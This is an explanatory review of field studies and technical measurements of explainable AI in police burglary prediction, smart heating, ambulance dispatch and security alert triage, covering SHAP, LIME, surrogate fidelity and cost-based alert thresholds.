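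Before observing the analysts, the researchers met with SKALA every two weeks for six months to adapt the tool. One of them then sat beside the analysts as they worked through a week's predictions. A few weeks later, the analysts spent about an hour using the tool however they liked. They could select an area on a map, see the ten most important attributes, and click on preset questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. The tool answered in sentences built from templates.

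The analysts liked it, partly because it gave them information they had never had, such as the number of crimes in an area and facts about its residents. Security analysts also ask for this kind of context. Two of the four said they now understood the model better. A third came away thinking the model was complex and hard to explain in lay terms, and the fourth could not connect the answers to their own idea of how SKALA makes predictions.

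The main obstacle was the attributes, which were mostly statistics about past offences, such as the number within a certain distance and period or the average time between them. Analysts think instead about the season, the type of offence or the nearest motorway. One said they could understand an explanation such as that burglars ignore a neighbourhood because its residents can't afford expensive watches. That would be easier to follow, but it would be a made-up reason for a prediction based on offence counts.

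Some analysts also struggled with counterfactuals, even when the statistical language was not the problem. One possible reason is that some counterfactuals give a police analyst nothing to check or change, unlike the night-shift analyst's counterfactual about the internet address. An invented example is "With two fewer burglaries within 400 metres last month, the system would not have marked this quarter." One analyst wanted to know why the system had left a certain area unmarked, which seems a more useful question because the answer might reveal a missed risk.

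### Explaining a stand-in for the police model

The tool explained a surrogate model, not the one the police use, because compliance rules kept the researchers from accessing the original. They trained the surrogate on historical data and the original model's labels. It used only 10 of 120 features and merged two risk levels into one.

The surrogate model imitated the police model poorly. Its recall, the share of the police model's at-risk areas that it also marked, ranged from 0.25 to 0.51 between regions. Its precision, the share of its own marks that matched the police model's, was about 0.63 where recall was lowest and 0.22 where recall was highest. If the police model marked 100 areas, the surrogate would mark about 40 in the lowest-recall region, with 25 matches, and about 230 in the highest-recall region, with 51 matches. It would therefore miss about half to three-quarters of the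 areas whose selection it was supposed to explain. The tool's importance scores came from LIME, which fits its own simple model to approximate the surrogate, so they were a further step removed from the police model.

Beer and colleagues consider this acceptable for a first look at how analysts would use such a tool. They expect the trouble with statistical attributes to occur with the real model too. This is likely, because the attributes came from the same kind of data. They are less sure about the counterfactuals, since a poor surrogate may produce odd ones. The positive results are also in doubt, because the analysts generally considered the explanations accurate but could not check this, and the two who felt they understood SKALA's model better had learned about a different model.

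### When the interpreter replaces the prediction

Beer and colleagues also draw on "uncertainty absorption", an idea from the sociology of organisations. One unit makes a decision from incomplete information and passes on only the decision, so the next unit doesn't have to deal with the doubts behind it. SKALA does this when it marks a quarter. An explanation shows the analyst some of these doubts, so she needs to know what she is allowed to do about them. If the reasons look weak, she might drop the area, forward it with a warning, or ask SKALA. Three of the four analysts said they would still have to clear up difficulties with SKALA directly, and the analysts suggested adding a text field for such questions.

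*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2021) uses the term "knowledge brokers" for people in the Dutch police whose job was to interpret predictions. According to Beer and colleagues' summary of the study, these intelligence officers mediated between data scientists and the users of an opaque model, and eventually replaced the model's predictions with their own.

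This may have improved the predictions, since a local intelligence officer can know about a gang or a building site that is missing from the data. It may also have filtered out surprising predictions. In the escape-route experiment, Dutch officers trusted advice more when it fitted their intuition, and a broker with the same tendency would pass on mostly what colleagues already believed. A patrol officer might not know whether she was relying on a model or on a colleague. Comparing both sets of predictions with later burglaries would help show which was better, though patrols would complicate the comparison if they prevented predicted burglaries.

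### Seven weeks with a radiator valve

People at home have nobody to interpret an AI system for them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 18 people in ten English households for seven weeks in early 2023. The participants used Squid, an app that controls a radiator valve. Whenever they changed the temperature by hand, Squid learned how warm they wanted the room at the current simulated energy price. It then adjusted the heating as the price changed.

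Squid's model related price to temperature with a separate straight line for each of five profiles, such as nights and weekends. Users could see the model itself on a chart, so no surrogate was needed. A page with four more detailed charts showed what the model had learned from each input and how certain it was.

After three weeks of normal use, the researchers simulated six cyberattacks on each household over the remaining four weeks. In two, they fed the model 40 false temperature settings that appeared in the app's event log. In two others, they did the same but hid the entries. In the last two, they tripled the energy prices for five hours, so that an undamaged model would set a lower temperature. Participants received training and earned £10 for each attack they diagnosed, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary thermostat owners.

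Even so, they made little use of the detailed charts. Before the attacks began, participants ranked six parts of the app by how much they used them, from 6 (most) to 1 (least). The detailed charts averaged 1.46, while everyone gave the main control panel a 6. The charts remained the least used part during the attacks. These findings rely on participants' own reports because the researchers had accidentally contaminated the records of page visits. One participant said that "a piece of information that doesn't drive a piece of action is pointless information", and another complained that four graphs were too many for a radiator.

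Participants turned to other parts of the app once they had a problem to solve. The event log, which described in words what the system had done, went from one of the least used parts to one of the most used. The simpler page with the price line and a gauge of price sensitivity also gained users. Measuring only the use of the detailed charts would therefore understate how much people looked for explanations.

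In a few cases, a chart clearly changed someone's judgement. Maya found the temperature set to 15°C and suspected an attack. The price line showed that the model would set it to about 15°C when energy cost 30p, so she concluded correctly that nothing was wrong. During a price attack, she and another participant, Simone, reasoned that the model was behaving logically and that someone must have changed the prices. Debora noticed one of the hidden attacks because the gauge looked wrong, although the log showed nothing.

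The same displays also misled people. Klara took a red gauge reading as proof of an attack, but Carrie's gauge was often red because of her own settings. Maya and her partner mistook the band of uncertainty around the price line for their comfort zone. All the households had the charts, so the study can't show whether the charts helped people detect more attacks.

The attacks also gave people less to look at, because the main remedy for false settings was to reset the profile, which erased what the model had learned. Anyone who expected to reset a profile again within a week would have had little reason to study a chart of their preferences. Resets of single profiles rose from an average of 0.7 in the first phase to 6.1 in the second, and one man said he had given up teaching the system.

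### When dispatchers stop using the system

Dispatchers also choose when to use the software. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examines how they use a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. When an event was more complex, they used the system less and more often chose an ambulance themselves. This is close to the opposite of what ambulance service managers want, because the services introduce such systems largely to help with complex situations.

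The paper concludes that transparency and trust are critical to making such systems work. Lower use in complex cases fits this conclusion, but it could also be calibrated reliance. Suppose the system chooses the best ambulance in 90% of simple events and 60% of complex ones, while an experienced dispatcher does so in 75% of both. She should follow it in simple events and override it in complex ones. An explanation that persuaded her to follow it every time would raise compliance but worsen her decisions. Usage figures can't distinguish a lack of trust from calibrated reliance unless someone also judges which assignments were better.

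Dispatchers weigh things that are hard to put into software. In interviews reported in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Swedish dispatchers described balancing one patient's need against the risk of leaving an area without an ambulance, while repeatedly reassessing the patients still waiting. The study also found that automation needs safeguards for judgement about context. An explanation that covers only the patient would leave out why the nearest ambulance should sometimes stay where it is.

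The usefulness of an explanation also depends on its timing. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) identifies three key decision points in the work of specialist dispatchers. They decide whether to open a call on the list, then decide again after reading its details, and again after listening in or watching video from the scene. They learn something new before each decision, and events elsewhere can interrupt them at any point. A list of reasons based on the written details may be useful at the second decision but out of date by the third, when the dispatcher has heard the patient breathing.

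### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence on how dispatchers respond to AI during real calls comes from a system at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses as an example of AI without explanations. One model transcribes the call, and a second uses the text to estimate whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The system updates this estimate every second and can show an alert to the dispatcher, who can then tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

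*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of these alerts. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers used a national register to confirm which patients had a cardiac arrest, and after further exclusions they analysed 654 calls.

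| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert suppressed (336) | Alert shown (318) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 min | 1.71 min | .90 |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 61.9% | 64.8% | .47 |

The alerts made no detectable difference to how often dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a realistic improvement. The researchers planned its size around a gain of ten percentage points, based on an earlier comparison of the model with dispatchers. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would mean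 recognising nearly three quarters of the arrests that dispatchers missed without alerts.

The timing is better evidence that dispatchers paid little attention to the alerts. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and those whose alert was suppressed recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

Dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, since about 82% of the alerts were false. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, or 2.7% more ambulances overall. A city might well accept this, depending on how many ambulances it has, but an individual dispatcher can't make that decision during a call.

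*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis of the system's errors by Blomberg and colleagues (2023). The model detected 84.5% of cardiac arrests, but only 17.1% of its alerts were correct. It often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. When the model misses an arrest, the dispatcher sees no alert, so an explanation attached to the alert could not help.

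The review found only one other randomised trial, by Spangler and colleagues. When ambulances were scarce, dispatchers with a computed risk assessment prioritised the right patient in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without it (p = .047). Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

### With and without reasons

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) compares two possible futures for the Copenhagen dispatchers' system, drawing on four workshops and published research. Its co-authors include Blomberg and Christensen, who helped to initiate the system. The study did not test an explanation with dispatchers, so it does not show whether reasons would have made them respond differently.

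In the first scenario, the system remains a black box, so its developers would have to justify it by its performance alone, with thorough trials covering every accent and dialect in Denmark. Amann and colleagues point out that a trial can succeed only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but dispatchers have little reason to do so before a trial has shown that the alerts help. Training could present the existing evidence and explain how to handle an alert, but dispatchers still could not recognise a confident mistake from the alert itself.

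In the second scenario, the screen highlights the words that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher could then notice a phrase she had dismissed earlier, or see that the system had reacted to something irrelevant. Amann and colleagues suggest using LIME, or a more specialised method if the company that owns the model cooperates. Someone would have to check that the highlighted words really influenced the model and that dispatchers could use them. Amann and colleagues conclude that the value of an explanation depends on technical feasibility, validation, the setting, the users and the system's role in the decision.

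The field studies support the condition about feasibility. In North Rhine-Westphalia, researchers could not access the police's own model and ended up explaining a poor imitation of it. Squid's users could inspect the actual model, but some still misread its uncertainty, so full access is not enough. An explanation has to be accurate and use terms the reader understands.

Validation is more complicated, because the alert and its explanation can fail separately. In a false alarm, the highlighted words might be "he's not responding", spoken about a man who is drunk. The explanation would be accurate, but it might make the false alarm more convincing. Amann and colleagues rightly say that adding explanations does not justify skipping clinical trials. They also cite evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to spot. That evidence is in tension with their claim that there would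 be "no valid argument" against a sound and intuitive explanation, because it would be a valid objection if the explanation led dispatchers to accept more false alarms.

Time pressure also matters. In the trial, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, so an explanation that takes ten seconds to read would use up half of the possible gain. But having time does not guarantee that people will use an explanation. The Squid users had weeks and mostly ignored the detailed charts, and the police analysts had an hour and still disliked the statistics. A few highlighted words might suit a dispatcher better than charts or statistics, since she has just heard them.

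Amann and colleagues' most ambitious claim concerns the system's role. They argue that if the system gives no reasons, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey or ignore it, so the software drives the decision and hardly deserves to be called decision support. This overlooks a check in the protocol they describe, which has the dispatcher respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then deciding. She can do this without knowing why the alert appeared, much as someone can look for a fire after hearing a smoke alarm.

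Such questions would also take little time. The trial randomised 5,242 suspected arrests over 16 months, about 11 a day for the whole dispatch centre, so ten more seconds of questions for each would add less than two minutes a day. The answers can mislead, since callers sometimes report normal breathing when the heart has stopped. Highlighted words might help the dispatcher decide what to ask, but that is a more modest benefit than turning the software into decision support.

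It is also unclear whether dispatchers were told to ask first. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers could ignore an alert, but had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately if they heeded it. More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who believed that heeding one meant sending a doctor would be slower to respond than one who only had to repeat a question. Changing that instruction might affect behaviour as much as adding an explanation.

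Amann and colleagues are more convincing when they oppose laws that would make explainability compulsory for every clinical system. They prefer to judge each system by its users and its task, and the AI Act allows this.

### Randomising the explanation

None of these field studies randomised the explanation itself. In Copenhagen, the researchers randomised an alert that gave no reasons, while all the police analysts and Squid households had explanations. Lee and colleagues searched for research on ambulance dispatch up to August 2026, and both of the randomised trials they found tested the AI aid as a whole. Their review can't rule out a trial of explanations alone, because it didn't cover policing or computer security and excluded conference papers and preprints, where much of the research on explanations appears. But it leaves open what effect explanations have in ambulance dispatch.

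Copenhagen's system would suit a trial of this kind because it already records when each alert appears, and a register later shows which patients had a cardiac arrest. All dispatchers would see the alerts, but only some would see the highlighted words. Researchers would need about 480 confirmed arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 93% to 97%, which would take about two years at the rate of the earlier trial. They would also have to count how often dispatchers sent a full response to false alerts. If the explanation increased both recognition and responses to false alerts, it might only have made dispatchers more likely to follow any alert, right or wrong.

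Randomising individual calls would be simplest but could hide the effect. A dispatcher who has learned from highlighted words that the system reacts to "snoring" will remember this on the next call, even if no words are highlighted. Assigning each dispatcher to one version for the whole trial would avoid this problem but require more calls, because some dispatchers are better than others to begin with.

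## Technical measurements: what explanations cost in accuracy, time and fidelity

Researchers can measure some drawbacks of explanations without involving users. A simpler model chosen because people can read it may predict less accurately, while an explanation added to a complex model may misdescribe how that model works. Either way, the explanation takes time to compute and read.

### Whether readable models predict less well

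An "interpretable" model is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests), or the logistic regression behind the Gothenburg ambulance prototype. Many developers assume that such models are less accurate than "black boxes" such as neural networks. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Babic and Cohen, in *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023), argue that the trade-off is real and that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They share Rudin's dislike of explanations added to black boxes, which they call "fool's gold", so the dispute is about how much accuracy an interpretable model loses.

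*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of black-box and interpretable models on two public data sets. One task was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which houses in an American county would sell for at least $645,000. The best black box, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was right 89% of the time on both tasks. The best interpretable model, logistic regression, was right 88% of the time. However, a baseline model that learned nothing from the inputs scored 77% and 75%, so there was limited room for differences.

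Bell and colleagues also looked only at the top quarter of each model's ranking, because schools and tax inspectors can't follow up every case. For students, the best models of both kinds were right in 77% of the cases they flagged. For houses, XGBoost was right in 85% and the best interpretable model in 78%. Security centres also have too few staff to investigate every alert. If a centre could investigate 100 alerts a day and the housing figures applied there, its analysts would find seven more real attacks a day with XGBoost than with the best interpretable model.

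The same study tested how well 336 people working in education or property understood the models by asking them to predict a model's output and name its most important input. They did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. With decision trees, they often chose the input at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. But the black box in this test was a random forest, not XGBoost, the model with the seven-point lead. Both methods combine many trees. On houses, the random forest's precision in the top quarter was 78%, the same as the decision tree's.

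Comparisons on network attacks also suggest that models people can read can be nearly as accurate as more complex ones. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested models that detect attacks that flood a system with traffic. A decision tree limited to five tests in a row had 20 possible endings. A tree without this limit had 85 and scored only 0.38 points higher on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Random forests and XGBoost reached similar accuracy, but anyone reading them would have to go through hundreds of trees.

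*Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) claims that a fully readable detector can equal or beat deep neural networks. It reports that the detector found every previously unseen attack in one data set, but that result means little without the number of false alarms. The paper also notes that early research routinely reported over 99% accuracy on standard intrusion data. If nearly every model scores that well, the data are too easy to show whether making a model readable lowers its accuracy.

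Improving a detector may also leave fewer alerts with readable explanations. *DeepWeave* (2026) describes a detector that combines written rules with a neural network. With 5 labelled examples, rules that were sufficient on their own accounted for 84.5% of attack alerts. With 500, they accounted for only 46.3%, so an analyst would get a fully readable reason for fewer than half of the alerts. The share fell because the network had improved and the system used more rules that depended on the network's output.

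Additive models fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so each input's contribution is visible. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one type, the Explainable Boosting Machine, as about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models compete well on tabular data but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. This could matter in security, where a late login, a new address and a large download may each be harmless but suspicious together. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) notes that these models can be "nonidentifiable", meaning that different sets of curves fit equally well, so the curve an analyst reads may be only one of several possible explanations.

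It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 data sets. On the 79 classification tasks, which are the same kind of task as alert triage, no method was consistently best, and the properties of the data did not predict which would perform best. The comparison included no black-box models, so it can't settle the dispute with Rudin.

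Rudin is probably right that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but a team still has to check whether it does on its own task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It sensibly recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much added complexity improves performance. A security team should measure this on rare attacks too, because even a small overall loss could mean missing the attacks it most needs to catch. Analysts who say they would give up some accuracy for better explanations may often have to give up very little. But most of these comparisons used tabular data, so they don't show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on emergency call audio or drone photographs.

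### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers

If a team keeps its black box, it can add an explanation with SHAP or LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which for input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in that average when *i* is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

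Suppose a model has only two inputs: whether there were many failed logins and whether the internet address is new. The table shows the model's scores and those of the surrogate, the simpler model LIME builds to imitate it.

| What is known | Model's score | LIME surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Failed logins only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| New address only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 |

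Failed logins add 0.20 to the score if they are counted first and 0.60 if they are counted after the address, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The address adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its value is 0.30. The starting score of 0.20 plus these two values gives the model's score of 0.90.

The sum is exact, but the bars can still mislead. An analyst who sees "failed logins +0.40" may think that failed logins alone would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.60, when they would raise it only to 0.40. Most of the increase comes from the combination of the two inputs, and SHAP divides that part equally between them. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 30 inputs there are over a billion possible groups, so general-purpose SHAP software tries only a sample of them.

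LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_k \pi(x_k)\,\bigl[f(x_k)-g(x_k)\bigr]^2$$

where *f* is the original model, the *x*ₖ are altered copies of the alert, and π gives more weight to copies that resemble it. If all four rows count equally, the best straight-line model starts at 0.10, adds 0.40 for failed logins and adds 0.30 for the address. It misses every score by 0.10, because adding two fixed amounts can't reproduce the effect of the combination.

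The surrogate's fidelity is R² = 0.86, meaning it accounts for about 86% of the variation in the model's four scores. With LIME's usual weights, it would fit better near the alert and worse elsewhere. The surrogate for the German police model had much lower fidelity.

Another way to measure fidelity is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the score for the night-shift analyst's alert fell from 0.87 to 0.25 without the failed logins and the address, those inputs mattered. If it fell only to 0.80, the explanation left out something important. PhishXplain's 96% correctness did not measure fidelity in this sense.

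### Testing explanations of security software

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) used such a removal test to compare six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files and one detected security flaws in program code. Three of the methods, including SHAP and LIME, treat the network as a black box and only observe how its output changes. The other three, called "white-box" methods, use the network's internal calculations.

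| Method | Average score as top inputs are removed (lower is better) | Top inputs that recur in another run | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (black-box) | 0.58 | 35% | 0.21 |
| SHAP (black-box) | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 |
| LEMNA (black-box) | 0.70 | 29% | 180 |
| Gradients (white-box) | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.43 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (white-box) | 0.45 | 100% | 0.01–0.05 |

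The middle column shows that the black-box methods can give different reasons when run twice on the same file, because they rely on random changes to the input. This should worry anyone who shows these explanations to staff, since an analyst who reopened an alert might find that most of the top ten reasons had changed, although neither the alert nor the model had. Even for the PDF detector, which had only 135 inputs, fewer than half of the top ten reasons recurred. More random changes should make the results steadier, but they would take longer to compute.

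Warnecke and colleagues used three other criteria. One was sparsity, which measures whether a method picks out only a few inputs, since nobody can review thousands. For one malicious app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant, while layer-wise relevance propagation marked 14.

"Completeness" measures whether a method can explain every output. On one Android malware detector, black-box methods would fail to usefully explain over 65% of the data, mainly harmless apps. These methods delete features at random and compare the resulting verdicts. A few features can make an app look malicious, so random deletions rarely change a harmless verdict to a malicious one, and the method has no differing verdicts to compare. The methods may therefore fail on "harmless" verdicts, the kind that misled analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial.

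"Robustness" measures whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation. None of the six methods did well. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could make an image classifier give a wrong answer with a normal-looking explanation, or build a model that produces harmless-looking outputs whenever LIME or SHAP tests it. Such attacks need access to parts of the system and are harder to carry out on program code than on photographs, but security software has to be designed with attempts in mind.

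The white-box methods did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods need access to the network's internals, which a security centre that buys its detector may not have. In that case, the researchers suggest using LIME, or training an imitation of the network and explaining that instead. In their tests, explanations of the imitation and the original shared about 70% of their top ten inputs for the Android detector and about 55% for the PDF detector.

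Explanations also exposed weaknesses in detectors with high measured accuracy. The PDF detector was 99.4% accurate, but it relied heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, as 88% of the malicious files and only 6% of the harmless ones did. An attacker might evade it by avoiding JavaScript. The detector also gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has little to do with security. A faithful explanation would include this number, and an analyst might reasonably conclude that the explanation was broken. This information is useful to the developer, who can fix the training data.

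### A later test with a different winner

In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia into important and irrelevant. To measure the faithfulness of explanations, they replaced random groups of inputs with baseline values and checked whether the network's output changed most for the groups the explanation rated most important. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. DeepLIFT, a white-box method, scored 0.76, compared with 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients.

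Integrated Gradients therefore came last on this measure, though Warnecke and colleagues had recommended it. They hadn't tested DeepLIFT because they considered it closely related to Integrated Gradients. The two studies used different networks, data and measures of fidelity, so each result may be right for its own setting. A team can't assume that the best method in a published table will describe the team's own model well.

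Kalakoti and colleagues also asked the centre's analysts which five inputs mattered most for judging an alert, and treated agreement with this list as a sign of a reliable explanation. DeepLIFT again did best, with about 3.4 of the five among its top inputs. But agreement with experts is different from fidelity. If a network relies on a quirk in its data, a faithful explanation will differ from the analysts' list, so choosing the method that best matches the list could hide the quirk and make the model look more sensible than it is.

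Both studies tested importance scores for inputs, so their results don't apply to reasons written by a language model. Developers could test a rationale such as "automated password guessing" much as they test a bar chart. They could remove the failed logins and see whether the verdict changes, then change something the rationale never mentions, such as the employee's department. If the first change makes no difference and the second reverses the verdict, the stated reason was not the real one, which developers couldn't learn by asking people whether the rationale is convincing.

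### Seconds per alert

Computing time is usually the smaller problem. Rastogi and colleagues quote an average of 3,832 alerts a day for a security centre. At the speeds Warnecke and colleagues measured, one computer would need about 19 minutes to explain them all with Integrated Gradients and about five hours with SHAP. LEMNA would need eight days, mainly because it was very slow on one of the Android detectors. These times come from 2019 hardware, and a centre could use several computers or explain only the alerts that someone opens. Delay matters more in emergency dispatch, where a dispatcher can't wait five seconds for an explanation of an estimate that changes every second.

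Reading time is harder to reduce because it uses up staff hours. In the experiment by Rajhans, the slowest style of explanation, the counterfactual, took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than the fastest, the written rationale. For every alert in a day, the difference would be

$$3{,}832 \times 4.5 \text{ seconds} = 17{,}244 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.8 \text{ hours}$$

This is an upper estimate, because the same source reports that centres ignore 62% of their alerts. If analysts read only the other 38%, the difference falls to about 1.8 hours.

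The extra time may be worth it if no other alerts are waiting. If counterfactuals really raise accuracy by seven percentage points over written rationales, as in that small study, each additional right answer would take about 64 more seconds of reading, which is little time if it prevents a break-in. But if alerts are waiting and the centre can't add staff, slower reading leaves more of them unread. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, one analyst would get through about 1,360 alerts with counterfactuals and 1,720 with rationales, and would judge more alerts correctly with the rationales.

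### When a 2% chance is enough to act

A confidence display takes less time to read, but the analyst has to know what to do with the number. Suppose that *p* is the probability of an attack, a false alarm costs *C*<sub>false</sub> and a missed attack costs *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

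$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of an attack. An analyst should then investigate an alert with a 5% chance, even though it is probably harmless. A small green bar marked "5%" would make the alert look safe to ignore, so the display should also show the threshold.

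The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real outcomes. Training can easily disrupt calibration. Kalakoti and colleagues trained their network on equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts, though only a tiny fraction of real alerts deserve close attention. If that fraction were 1 in 100, an alert scored at 50% by a network calibrated on the balanced data would have only about a 1% chance of being important. Developers can correct such scores by comparing them with known outcomes from normal operation.

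The probability must also be based on the cases the user still has to decide. In the Copenhagen trial, about 18% of all cardiac-arrest alerts were correct, but only about 3.4% of those that dispatchers had not already acted on. A dispatcher who still has doubts after talking to the caller should assume a probability closer to the lower figure.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the cost-based rule on a public set of network attacks. They assumed a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. They compared this rule, applied to calibrated scores, with a standard threshold of 50% and an overcautious one of 70%, both applied to uncalibrated scores.

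| Model and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, cost-based | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, cost-based | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

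Compared with the 50% threshold, the cost-based rule cut the total cost to about a sixth for logistic regression and a fifteenth for the random forest. These reductions are large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. Missed attacks fell sharply, while false alarms rose by half or more. The formula assumes the same cost for every false alarm, but in a centre that already ignores most of its alerts, each extra one may do more harm than the last because it takes attention away from a real attack.

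The comparison also favours the cost-based rule. A 50% threshold makes sense when both kinds of error cost the same, so it was bound to do poorly when a miss counted ten times as much. The simulation didn't include a policy of investigating every alert, which would miss no attacks and cost one unit per harmless alert. This policy would beat the cost-based rule with logistic regression if the data contained fewer than about 43,000 harmless alerts. The results also can't show how much calibration contributed, because the cost-based rule changed the threshold too.

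Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule that sends any highly uncertain alert for investigation. The rule never changes a decision, because they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, and alerts above the 9% threshold are already investigated.

The three rules are called "interface conditions", but no one looked at an interface. The simulated analysts always obeyed a fixed threshold, which software could do without them. A real analyst is useful because she can revise the probability of an attack. If an alert has a 5% chance of being an attack and she knows that the engineer is travelling in the country the login came from, she may lower the estimate to 0.5%, which is below the 2% threshold, and can then close the alert.

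Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 25 people from their university and 15 practitioners but have not run it, citing limited resources and ethics approval. Each participant would sort the same alerts with all three displays, in varying order. The study would measure missed attacks, false alarms and decision time.
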